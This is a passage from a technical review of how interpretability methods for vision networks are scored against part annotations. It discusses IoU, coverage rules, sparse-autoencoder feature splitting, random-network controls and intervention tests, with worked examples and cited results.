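If two masks divide a wheel exactly in half and include nothing else, each contains half of the wheel's pixels, and its union with the part mask is the whole wheel. Each therefore has an IoU and a coverage of 0.5. The rule attaches a label only if coverage exceeds 0.5, so neither factor would be called "wheel". With a split of 55 to 45, the larger piece would get the label and an IoU of 0.55, and the smaller would get no label.

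Both motorbike factors passed the test, so their masks must overlap on the wheels rather than cover separate halves. Their IoUs imply that more than half of each mask lies outside the wheels. If wheels fill 15% of the pixels and each mask fills a quarter, the two coverages are 0.62 and 0.60, so the masks share at least a fifth of the wheel pixels. The heat maps may still peak on different halves, a difference that the loose cut-off would blur in the masks.

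The rule names two untidy factors but would have left two tidy ones unnamed. Merging all the factors that fall on one part, as many-to-one matching does, would give the tidy halves a perfect score, but the score would be the same if the network did not distinguish top from bottom.

### How the part list affects the best k

On the iCoseg photographs, the average IoU over best matches peaks at a k between 3 and 5. Collins and colleagues attribute this partly to the annotations' level of detail, and give the example of two factors that split a leg into thigh and ankle.

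Here is that example with invented numbers. At k = 3, the factors match an animal's head, torso and legs perfectly. At k = 4, the leg factor splits into a thigh factor with 60% of the leg pixels and an ankle factor with the other 40%. The average IoU depends on which parts the annotators drew:

| Annotated parts | Average IoU at k = 3 | Average IoU at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Head, torso, leg | 1.00 | 0.75 |
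| Head, torso, thigh, ankle | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The heat maps are the same in both rows, but the best k is 3 in the first and 4 in the second. With perfect factors, the best k always equals the number of annotated parts.

The published labels for the five iCoseg sets name three to five parts per set, not counting the background, so the peak is about where we would expect it from the part lists alone. This could be a coincidence, since the fixed mask size also lowers the scores at high k. The factors become more localized, but each mask still fills about a quarter of the pixels. Either way, the peak is poor evidence that the network itself divides objects into three to five pieces.

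Some classes already have finer part labels. PASCAL-Part separates the upper and lower legs of cows, but the cow scores used merged labels. Scoring the factors at several values of k against both the merged and the original masks would show whether the best k changes, and would require no new annotation.

### Factors without a name

At k = 4, one motorbike factor marks people. It could get the right name only because the candidates included masks for people, who aren't parts of a motorbike. With motorbike parts alone, the rule might have called the factor "saddle", because a mask over the rider can easily contain more than half of the saddle.

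The factor's IoU is only 10% and its coverage is above 0.5, so about nine tenths of its mask lies outside the people, even if the strongest activations are all on riders. If the mask fills a quarter of the pixels, people fill between 2.5% and 5.6%. Collins and colleagues describe the factor as emerging at k = 4, although their results also list a "person" factor at k = 2, with an IoU of 9%.

The third motorbike factor at k = 3 is labeled "headlight", but that name is probably wrong, since its IoU with the headlights is only 1%. It may mark the engine or the frame, which PASCAL-Part does not annotate on motorbikes. A reader of the table would conclude that the network has a poor headlight detector, when it may have a good detector for something else.

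### Filters as part detectors

Comparing the annotations with what people see in the same activations can show how often an annotation is coarser than the factor or lacks its name. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, made this comparison for single filters of an AlexNet fine-tuned to detect the objects in PASCAL VOC.

Their first experiment used PASCAL-Part. They merged some labels, dropped very small and very rare parts, and fitted a box around each remaining part mask, which left 105 parts from 16 object classes. Testing a filter as a detector for a part went as follows:

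1. Crop each photograph to the object and warp the crop to a fixed size.
2. Find every local maximum in the filter's activation map and take the region of the image that influences it.
3. Turn this region into a box with a regressor, a linear formula trained separately for each filter and part. It predicts the centre, width and height of the part's box from the position of the peak and the nine activations around it.
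4. Count the box as correct if its IoU with a true box is at least 0.4.
5. Rank all boxes by activation and compute average precision (AP), which is high if the filter finds most instances of the part with few false alarms.

The regressor compensates for coarse responses. It can learn to shift and shrink the box, so a filter that always peaks slightly below a cat's ear still counts as an ear detector. The regressor raised mean AP from 6.1% to 19.0% for the best filter per part in the last convolutional layer.

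Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also searched for combinations of filters, since one filter may respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle. They used a genetic algorithm, which recombined and randomly altered the better combinations in a population of 200 for 100 generations. The resulting combinations averaged about 19 filters and reached a mean AP of 24.2%. The same number of individually best filters reached 18.8%, because these often responded to the same aspect of a part.

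| Part | Best filter, layer 1 | Best filter, layer 5 | Best combination, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse torso | 48.7% | 65.2% | 72.3% |
| Cat head | 16.8% | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| Cow head | 12.9% | 24.6% | 41.7% |
| Horse ear | 0.9% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Mean of 105 parts | 9.0% | 19.0% | 24.2% |

A part counted as having emerged if its best combination in layer 5 had an AP above 30%. By this criterion, 34 of the 105 parts emerged. A looser criterion, which required recall above 50% and ignored false alarms, gave 71. It resembles the coverage rule, and the gap between the two counts shows how much a rule that ignores false alarms can overstate a detector's performance.

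Most of the experimental choices favoured the network. It was tested on images it had been trained on, and the crops removed most of the background. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore consider 34 a modest number and conclude that earlier claims about part detectors, which were based on looking at a few images, were too strong.

Even the 34 may include too many large parts. In layer 1, whose filters respond to edges and colours in a tiny region, the best filter reached an AP of 48.7% for horse torsos. Without the regressor, its AP was zero. Since every crop is centred on a horse, a large box near the middle will often overlap the torso by 0.4, so the regressor can produce a correct box with little information from the filter. Passing the 30% mark is better evidence for cat heads, because the best layer-1 filter reached only 16.8% on them.

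### Parts that people named

The second experiment dropped the fixed list of parts. For each of the 256 filters in layer 5 and each of the 16 classes, an expert annotator saw the ten images that activated the filter most, with the active regions highlighted. If at least seven showed the same concept, the annotator named it and classified it as a part, a background or something else. Two annotators divided the classes between them and gave the same type of answer to 79% of the questions they both answered.

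On average, only 7% of the filters responded to a part of a given class. Another 3% responded to backgrounds such as grass or road. A further 10% responded to other things, mostly colours and textures, but also pieces of a part, groups of parts, or regions half on a part and half on the background. The annotators could identify no pattern in the remaining filters.

Few filters qualified, but together they covered many parts. The annotators found filters for 59 of the parts labeled in PASCAL-Part, compared with 34 in the first experiment, and for 29 parts it doesn't label, a third of the 88 they named. Five of these unlabeled parts are on bicycles (frame, hub, spokes, tire and tube) and four are on bottles (base, finish, neck and shoulder). The annotators also added "rim" for motorbikes.

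Conversely, ten of the 34 parts from the first experiment were missing from the annotators' answers. Four were animal torsos, where the annotators preferred "back" or "belly", and four were sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus. The network may have learned to distinguish backs from bellies, which the label "torso" combines. A filter for bellies would then get a low IoU with torsos even if it detected bellies accurately.

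But the increase from 34 to 59 reflects a different test as well as better names. The annotators saw only the ten images with the strongest responses for each filter and class, while AP counts every instance and every false alarm. A filter that marks bellies in its top ten images might mark many other things in the next hundred. The 29 on the list are best treated as candidates to annotate and test on the full dataset.

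Some filters may respond to things people have no word for. One filter responds to wheels in car images, legs in cow images and paws in cat images. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that a more abstract stimulus may link these parts. All three are places where an object touches the ground, but nobody has tested whether that explains the filter's responses.

### How sparse autoencoders split concepts

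Large dictionaries make the mismatch more common. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as what happens when several narrower latents in a larger autoencoder replace one broad latent in a small one. The narrow latents hardly overlap, and together they cover about the same inputs as the broad one. If several latents split a part evenly, none covers more than half of it, so none gets the part's name under the coverage rule, however precise it is.

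PartImageNet has a single label for an animal's head, so separate latents for the snout, eyes and ears would each get a low IoU with it, even if they were perfectly consistent. A model can also split a part by appearance, with separate latents for the heads of different breeds. Pardyl and colleagues gave DisParQ its attributes partly to prevent this.

A related failure is absorption, where a general latent doesn't activate on some of its examples because a more specific latent activates instead. If a "dog's head" latent replaces the general "head" latent on all dogs, and dogs account for 30% of the head pixels in the dataset, the general latent's IoU can't exceed 0.70. Absorption happens because the sparsity penalty in the training objective is higher when both latents are active on a dog's head than when only the specific one is.

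*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". In its language-model example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits into latents for digits, letters and other patterns as the dictionary grows. If dictionary learning produces such splits, they aren't evidence that the network lacks the general concept. Likewise, separate latents for rims and spokes wouldn't show that a vision network has no concept of a wheel.

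Another cause is specific to images. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, published in October 2026, proves that shuffling the patches of an image leaves an ordinary autoencoder's training objective unchanged. The objective therefore does not favour one latent that covers a whole region over several that cover scattered pieces of it.

The proposed encoder describes each patch in two steps. It first uses the 12 nearest patches, but not the patch itself, to predict which latents should be active. A second set of latents then accounts for what the prediction missed. The training objective encourages neighbouring patches to agree in the first set and to differ in the second.

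The paper tests this on synthetic data with 256 known concepts, some spread over smooth regions and others confined to small spots. In 300 matched comparisons for each of four types of autoencoder, the new version recovered the true concepts better every time for three types and 85% of the time for the fourth. The data didn't follow the paper's model exactly, but they contained the mixture of smooth and local patterns that the method assumes.

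On photographs from ADE20K, the paper compared autoencoders with 3,072 latents, about 16 of them active per patch, trained on DINOv2 activations. These are the results for the type called TopK:

| Measure | Ordinary | With neighbouring patches |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of best latent with class masks, relative to a supervised classifier | 57.5% | 65.4% |
| Region coherence | 15.5 | 25.9 |
| Share of activation variance reconstructed | 70.4% | 52.4% |

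Region coherence measures how much more similar the latents of two patches are when the patches lie in the same annotated region than when they are the same distance apart but in different regions. It isn't sufficient by itself. In a separate test, increasing the spatial penalty a hundredfold raised coherence further but made agreement with class masks collapse.

These scores don't show that the new latents match parts better, because the ADE20K classes are mostly whole objects and scene regions, such as cars and walls. If an ordinary autoencoder has separate latents for a car's wheels, doors and windows, replacing them with one latent for the whole car would raise both the agreement and the coherence, since neither measure can distinguish a correct division into parts from fragmentation.

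The loss of reconstruction accuracy is another reason for caution, because it was largest for patterns that change quickly from patch to patch. The paper describes these as frequencies "where concepts do not live", which seems too strong for parts. An eye or a distant wheel fills one or two patches on a 16 × 16 grid, so one would look for it in such patterns. Scoring both autoencoders on PartImageNet's parts would help to distinguish repaired fragments from lost parts.

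### A real subpart or an arbitrary fragment

A factor for the top half of a wheel and one that picks up a random half of the wheel's pixels both have an IoU of 0.5 with the wheel annotation, so IoU can't distinguish them. Neither can pureness, which *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) reports alongside IoU for PASCAL-Part. Pureness is high when a concept lies mainly within one part, so the two factors score equally well, and higher than a factor that spills onto the road.

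The same paper also examines whether a concept stays on the same region of an object when the viewpoint changes. The top of the wheel would pass this test, and the random half would fail. The test needs a 3D model of the object, or at least reliable correspondences between photographs.

Repeating the discovery is easier. A split between top and bottom isn't an accident of initialization if 20 factorizations from different starting values all produce it, but it probably is if some separate left from right instead. Choi and colleagues provide some support for this kind of test. They generated synthetic activations from known dictionaries in 16 settings and trained several types of autoencoder with different random seeds. The more closely the learned dictionaries agreed between seeds, the closer they were to the true one (r = 0.90). The correlation was 0.99 for the strengths of the latents.

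Each point in these correlations is a whole dictionary, so they provide little evidence about whether an individual latent is real. An algorithm can also make the same unnecessary split every time. If dictionary learning always breaks up hierarchies, agreement between seeds shows that the split is repeatable but doesn't show whether the network uses it.

For that reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls for causal tests of whether split latents have distinct roles. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did part of this by setting one filter at a time to zero and measuring how far the score for the correct class fell. About nine filters per class had a clear effect. Of these, 40% responded to parts and 30% to other concepts, mostly pieces of parts or groups of parts. On bicycles, some of the most influential filters responded to pieces of the wheel, such as its bottom.

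So a network can respond to the bottom of a wheel, although this was a single filter in AlexNet and the motorbike factors come from VGG-19. The filter could respond to the curve of the lower rim or to the place where the wheel meets the road. Turning the photographs upside down would help distinguish the two. A factor for the curve should move to the other half of the wheel, while a factor for contact with the road should stay where the wheel meets the road.

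### Finer part datasets

One remedy is to annotate smaller parts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* that clusters of activations cover the whole object, while typical keypoint datasets mark only a few points, so they created denser annotations. However, some of their clusters responded to several parts that look alike, and dividing the labels further would not fix that.

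*SPIN* (Myers-Dean, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) adds a level of subparts to PartImageNet, with 106,324 annotations of 203 kinds of subpart in 10,387 images. The researchers chose the categories by having GPT-4 list the visible subparts of each part, then editing the list by hand. The labels for a bicycle wheel include tire, rim, spokes, fork and hub, and those for a bird's leg include thigh, knee and ankle. A factor that separates thigh from ankle could therefore match a label, at least for birds.

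Subpart annotations still have no label for the top or bottom of a wheel. Suppose the tire fills 40% of a wheel, the spokes 45%, and the rim and hub the rest. A mask of the wheel's top half contains half of each subpart. Its IoU is 0.29 with the tire and 0.31 with the spokes, both lower than its 0.50 with the whole wheel. A factor that matches the spokes exactly would instead have an IoU of 0.45 with the wheel and 1 with the spokes. Scoring a factor at both levels can thus confirm that it matches a named subpart, but it doesn't explain a factor that cuts across all the subparts.

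The way these lists are made favours divisions that people can name and outline. Myers-Dean and colleagues left out ambiguous ones, such as the tip, shaft and base of a tail. *PartNeXt* (2025), a dataset of three-dimensional objects, divides each object by function and manufacture down to pieces that can't be subdivided further. The top of a wheel isn't manufactured separately, so this kind of hierarchy doesn't include it at any level.

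Low scores on subparts are also hard to interpret. More than half of the annotations in SPIN are smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, so small grids are a serious limit. Even models told what to look for did poorly on subparts. The best of them, without training on SPIN, had a mean IoU of about 86% for objects, 40% for parts and 14% for subparts. Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, reached only 50% on subparts even when given the correct box around each one. A factor with an IoU of 20% on spokes might therefore be a fairly good spoke detector.

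A label can also be finer than the factor. Klotz and colleagues matched a group of latents to the bird attribute "orange upperparts". The four images with the strongest activations all showed orange birds, but the orange wasn't confined to the upperparts. The latents seem to represent the colour but not its position, so scoring them against a label that combines the two penalizes them for ignoring position.

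A short program could test the motorbike factors without a new dataset by cutting every wheel mask in PASCAL-Part along its horizontal midline and comparing each factor with both halves. If the heat maps separate top from bottom, each factor should have a clearly higher IoU with its own half than with the other. Because these labels came from looking at the heat maps, the comparison should use photographs that were not used in the factorization.

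## What controls and interventions show about a good score

An IoU of 40% between a factor and cow heads, about what Collins and colleagues reported, measures only how well the factor marks heads. It doesn't show that the factor marks them better than an uninformative method would, or that the network uses the factor to recognise cows. Testing the first claim requires a control, which means running the same scoring procedure on something that can't have discovered heads. Testing the second requires an intervention, which means changing the image or the activations and measuring the effect.

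### Rotating the axes of a layer

Bau and colleagues used a control to test whether single units match concepts because training gives each unit a meaning of its own, or because almost any direction in a trained layer matches something. They took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and multiplied every feature vector f(x) by a random rotation matrix Q, which made each of the 256 new channels a weighted mixture of all 256 old ones. The rotation loses no information, because applying Qᵀ before the later layers g undoes it. If r = Qf(x), then g(Qᵀr) = g(f(x)), so the rotated network makes exactly the same predictions as the original.

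Rotating the layer's axes cut the number of unique detectors, which counts the distinct concepts that have a matching unit, by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The matches therefore depend on the particular axes that training produced, and a layer can lose most of them without becoming less useful to a classifier. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, also made units significantly less interpretable, while the network's accuracy stayed about the same (50.5% against 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

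The rotated layer still had a fifth as many detectors as the original, so any set of directions in a trained layer produces some matches.

The rotation test doesn't carry over directly to factorization. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so k-means or PCA would return the same heat maps from the rotated layer. NMF couldn't run, because the rotation introduces negative numbers. A comparable control for Deep Feature Factorization would keep the trained layer, replace the rows of W with arbitrary directions, and solve only for H. Lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 would be too easy to beat, because any two of them have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 and would give similar heat maps. The feature vectors of three randomly chosen patches would be a harder test. If they also reached nearly 40% on cow heads, the score would be due mostly to the network's features rather than the factorization.

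### Untrained autoencoders

Klotz and colleagues compared trained sparse autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. On both birds and everyday scenes, they checked whether each metric could tell the three apart:

| Metric | What it measures | Untrained autoencoder | Random activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Agreement between latents and labels | Clear drop | Clear drop |
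| Image-edit score | Whether latents respond when a label changes | Near zero | Near zero |
| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Little change | Little change |
| FMS | How well a predictor can relate latents to labels | Little change on birds, drop on scenes | Little change on birds, drop on scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay close together | Strong rise | Drop |

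The rise in the last row probably occurs because an untrained encoder multiplies each image's vector by a random matrix, which roughly preserves distances between images. The encoder therefore does well on a test of whether neighbouring images stay neighbours, although it has learned nothing about birds.

The comparison is a little unfair to MS and FMS. Klotz and colleagues averaged both over all latents, and they acknowledge that these scores weren't designed to judge a whole autoencoder. Their own matching score doesn't use heat maps, so the experiment can't show what an untrained autoencoder would score on part masks, but it is a good reason to measure this.

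To measure a ceiling, they also trained a supervised classifier for each label on the same image vectors. On the bird attributes, every type of autoencoder scored well below that ceiling. The network's output contained information about the attributes that no single latent or small group of latents captured. Likewise, a factor could have a low IoU even when the network represents the part quite well.

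### Untrained networks

Running an untrained autoencoder on a trained network tests the discovery method, but testing what the network has learned requires running a working discovery method on an untrained network.

Bau and colleagues came close to this by scoring snapshots of their scene network during training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps, or 2.56 million images. Under their strict thresholds, the architecture alone doesn't produce part detectors.

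Results from language models are less reassuring. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can have latents with high automatic interpretability scores, similar to those from a fully trained model. These scores measure how well a written description of a latent agrees with its activations. One possible reason for the similarity is that a random network preserves or amplifies structure already in its input.

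Many cows are brown and most fields are green, and an untrained convolutional network still passes on differences in colour. Factorizing its activations might therefore separate the cow from the field, and a mask that covers most of a cow will overlap well with the neck and torso. Putting an untrained VGG-19 through the same factorization, threshold and naming would show how much of the published 59.48% for the neck and torso requires training.

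### Partly random autoencoders

A control that has learned nothing is easy to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used harder ones. They trained autoencoders on a language model while keeping part of each at or near its random starting values. They fixed the dictionary directions in one version and the encoder, which determines what activates each latent, in another. In a third, the directions could move, but their cosine similarity to their starting values had to stay at 0.8 or above.

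These restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on automatic interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72). They scored about the same on a causal test of whether changing latents makes targeted changes to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). A partly random dictionary can therefore score as well as a learned one on an intervention test.

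The version with a limit of 0.8 is less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn a lot. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction starts almost perpendicular to any given concept. If it moves until its similarity to the starting point falls to 0.8, it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 to the concept. Some of the close results may come from this learning rather than from a weakness in the metrics.

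Korznikov and colleagues also generated activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which were active far more often than others. All four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. TopK, the fourth type, recovered 43%. This suggests checking rare parts separately, because an autoencoder could reconstruct photographs of cows well and still have no latent for horns.

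### Baselines that know the object but not its parts

Some uninformative methods score much better than chance. In the part retrieval test of Pardyl and colleagues, DisParQ's top result showed the same part in 79.7% of cases, compared with 43.9% for an oracle given only which groups of part labels occur together. Such an oracle can distinguish a quadruped's parts from a car's, but not the quadruped's head from its feet.

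Two sparse autoencoders with 1,024 latents did slightly worse than this, PatchSAE with 41.9% and MSAE with 41.4%. Both would have looked successful compared with a random choice among all regions, but the comparison with the oracle gives no evidence that they distinguish parts rather than kinds of object.

The same idea works for IoU and needs only the part masks. One scores a mask of the whole cow against every part. If the neck and torso make up 60% of a cow's pixels, this mask has an IoU of 60% with them, about the same as the factor's 59.48%. If the head makes up 20%, the mask scores only 20% on it, half the factor's score. The factor's lower score, on the head, would then be better evidence that it separates parts.

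### Editing one thing in an image

A latent can match a label because it responds to something that often appears with the labeled object. Klotz and colleagues found a latent that matched "sports ball" in COCO. The four images that activated it most all had to do with tennis, but one had no visible ball, so the latent may represent tennis. One test is to remove the ball from a photograph and leave the court and the player. If the latent stays active, it wasn't responding to the ball.

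To do this systematically, they used Flux2, an image-editing model, to make pairs of images. In one set, a single attribute of a bird changes, such as from a solid to a spotted breast, while its pose and background stay the same. In the other, one kind of object disappears from a scene. Automatic and human checks left 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. Not all the bird edits are clean. In a blind recheck, reviewers rejected 10.7% of a sample that had passed the automatic filter.

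The score, called TAPAScore, uses the small groups of latents already matched to each label on ordinary images. A group counts as on if at least one of its latents is active. For each pair:

1. Take the group matched to the attribute that the edit adds. Record +1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it doesn't change.
2. Do the same for the group matched to the attribute that the edit removes.
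3. Average each over all pairs to get Δ_add and Δ_rem. The score is Δ_add − Δ_rem.

Suppose 100 edits turn solid breasts into striped ones. The "striped" group switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, so Δ_add = 0.55. The "solid" group switches off in 40 and on in 10, so Δ_rem = −0.30. The score is 0.85 out of a possible 2. The maximum for scenes is 1 because those edits only remove objects, so the two datasets' scores aren't directly comparable.

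Random switching in both directions cancels out in this average, so Klotz and colleagues also counted changes in groups matched to attributes that the edit had left alone. On average, 12% of these groups switched on or off for scenes and 21% for birds. They consider these rates low, but the rate for birds means that the response to an edit is less selective than the main score might suggest.

### When matching improves and the edit score falls

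In Klotz and colleagues' experiments with CLIP embeddings of birds, only the TopK autoencoder's corrected matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, but its edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. Someone who chose the dictionary by its matching score would have picked one whose latents responded poorly to the attributes they matched.

One possible cause is that latents in large dictionaries become narrower. For example, several latents might each respond to one striped species. Together they match "striped breast" well on ordinary photographs, but they may all stay inactive when an edit paints stripes on a species that normally has none.

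Two other types of autoencoder, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, didn't show this pattern on birds, where the two scores rose and fell together. On scenes, the edit score declined in the largest dictionaries for three of the four types, while the matching score held steady or improved. Across all the configurations, the correlation between matching and edit scores was positive for birds, close to zero for scenes with groups of latents, and negative for scenes with single latents. The decline was milder with DINOv2 than with CLIP. A good matching score is therefore some evidence that a latent responds to the labelled thing, but how much depends on the dataset, the network and the autoencoder.

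A part version of the test would need edits such as removing a cow's horns or a motorbike's wheels. It could also use the heat maps to check whether the factor fades where the part used to be.

### Where a latent activates and what activates it

Even a heat map in the right place can mislead, because attention lets a patch token carry information from elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* describes a CLIP latent labelled "despair" whose strongest activation is on a patch of floor in the background. Tracing the activation back through the network showed that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and that the latent activates only if there is also a frowning face. The latent's mask would have an IoU of zero with the pills.

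To check such tracings, the researchers started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original one by one. The latent recovered much faster when they began with the patches the tracing had ranked highest than when they began with the patches where the latent had been most active. For latents with well-placed heat maps, the tracing still helped a little.

Most latents don't behave like "despair". The researchers inspected the first 100 latents in each layer and found few misplaced ones before layer 9. The share peaked at about 14% at layer 22. They concede that this judgement is subjective. The first 100 may also be unrepresentative, because the researchers used Matryoshka autoencoders, which build their dictionary in nested stages. The earliest latents have to reconstruct the activations without the later ones, so they are probably broader than average.

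This is a bigger worry for part scores in late transformer layers than in early ones. It could make a score too low, as with the pills, or it could make a mask on a cow's head look like a head detector when the evidence came from the body.

Two latents can also activate in the same place for different reasons. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows a pair that activate on nearly the same patches of birds, although one represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. Any overlap score would treat them as the same.

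### Amplifying or removing a latent

Gu and colleagues tell such latents apart by changing a latent's strength on the patches where it is most active, passing the result through the rest of the network, and using a separate decoder to turn it back into a picture. When they amplified one latent that seemed to concern tails in general, the tail feathers in the picture turned bright white.

They tested whether these altered pictures help by asking GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model that can process images, which of two similar photographs would activate a latent more. On one set of birds, it was right 66.3% of the time after seeing only photographs that strongly activate the latent. Adding photographs that barely activate it raised this to 73.0%, and then adding the altered pictures raised it to 74.8%. The altered pictures helped in seven of eight such comparisons, but never by more than 1.8 points.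 The photographs that barely activate the latent helped more, and anyone naming factors by hand could use them too.

Control over single latents was also unreliable. When Gu and colleagues fed the altered pictures back into the network, the latent had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

None of this shows that the network uses a latent, since the decoder that draws the pictures isn't part of the network. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing it. Changing the patch latents that seemed most important for a latent of the classification token changed that latent's activation by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen active latents. The important latents also received larger changes, but even per unit of change their effect was about ten times as large. So the network's last layer depends on some patch latents far more than on others.

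Pardyl and colleagues remove one concept at a time from DisParQ's description of an image and measure how much the score for the predicted class drops. In their examples, the four most important concepts account for 56% to 100% of the total drop. But these predictions come from DisParQ's own decoder, which learned to approximate DINOv2's summary of the image. A large drop shows that the decoder relies on the concept, but DINOv2 may compute its summary differently. Pardyl and colleagues also caution that finding coherent concepts doesn't establish that a prediction is causally grounded.

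Setting single filters to zero, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the original network makes the prediction. One could do the same with Deep Feature Factorization. Let h be the column of H for the head factor and w the matching row of W. One would subtract hw from the activations A, set any negative values to zero, and run the remaining layers of VGG-19. The classifier's score for the animal might fall simply because the activations have become unusual, so to show that the classifier uses the head factor, the drop would have to exceed the one that follows from removing an equal amount of activation along some other direction.

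### Tests of the metrics themselves

IoU does fairly well when researchers test the metrics instead of the factors. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by deleting or adding labels at random, and five reliably fell in both cases: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Many of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a factor marks tails perfectly, and tails fill 1% of the pixels. If someone labels another 1% of the pixels "tail" at random, IoU falls from 1 to 0.50, but accuracy (the share of pixels on which mask and label agree) falls only to 0.99.

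Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing is a minimum requirement, so they also tested the metrics on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. A good metric should score each neuron's correct explanation above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, the area under the precision-recall curve 0.84, and IoU 0.81. IoU came fourth even though its threshold had been tuned on a separate set of neurons. This is probably because turning activations into zeros and ones discards information, and no single threshold suits every neuron.

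Thresholding a heat map can hide where a factor responds most strongly. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 10 of them on a cow's head. One factor has the value 10 on the head, 1 on 15 pixels of grass, and 0 elsewhere. A second factor swaps the first two values, with 1 on the head and 10 on the grass. If the mask keeps the top quarter of the pixels, both factors have the same mask and an IoU of 0.40, but their correlations with the head mask are 0.99 and −0.06. Correlation needs no threshold, so reporting it next to IoU would be an easy way to spot such cases. However, these tests used image-level labels for vision models, so it is still unclear whether correlation also ranks part heat maps better.

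Gu and colleagues are more critical of IoU. They had a language model describe latents from four kinds of evidence, automatically located each description in the image, and compared that region with the place where the latent was active. The mean IoU stayed between 0.232 and 0.248 for all four, and they conclude that overlap is too insensitive for fine distinctions. But the descriptions didn't differ much in quality either. The language model picked the right photograph between 62.9% and 67.3% of the time when using them. The automatic method may also have located small details of birds poorly, a problem that hand-drawn part masks don't have.

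### The case for IoU

Once a dataset has part masks, computing IoU for a new method takes only one pass through the network and some pixel counting. The edit test required thousands of generated images and people to check them, and editing one part of an animal without changing the rest would be even harder.

Bau and colleagues also value IoU as an objective score that is comparable across networks. The comparison is fair only if the mask size, scoring grid and matching rule stay the same, but two groups that meet those conditions need to share only the dataset to compare their methods.

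IoU is designed to measure location. If removing a factor lowers a classifier's score for cows, the factor might lie on the cow's head, its legs or the grass. Someone who wants to outline legs in thousands of photographs needs to know where the mask falls, whether or not the classifier uses the factor. Interventions also depend on a good match. The edit score of Klotz and colleagues tests only the latents that their matching procedure selected, so if the procedure selects the wrong ones, a low edit score may reveal little about how the autoencoder represents the attribute.
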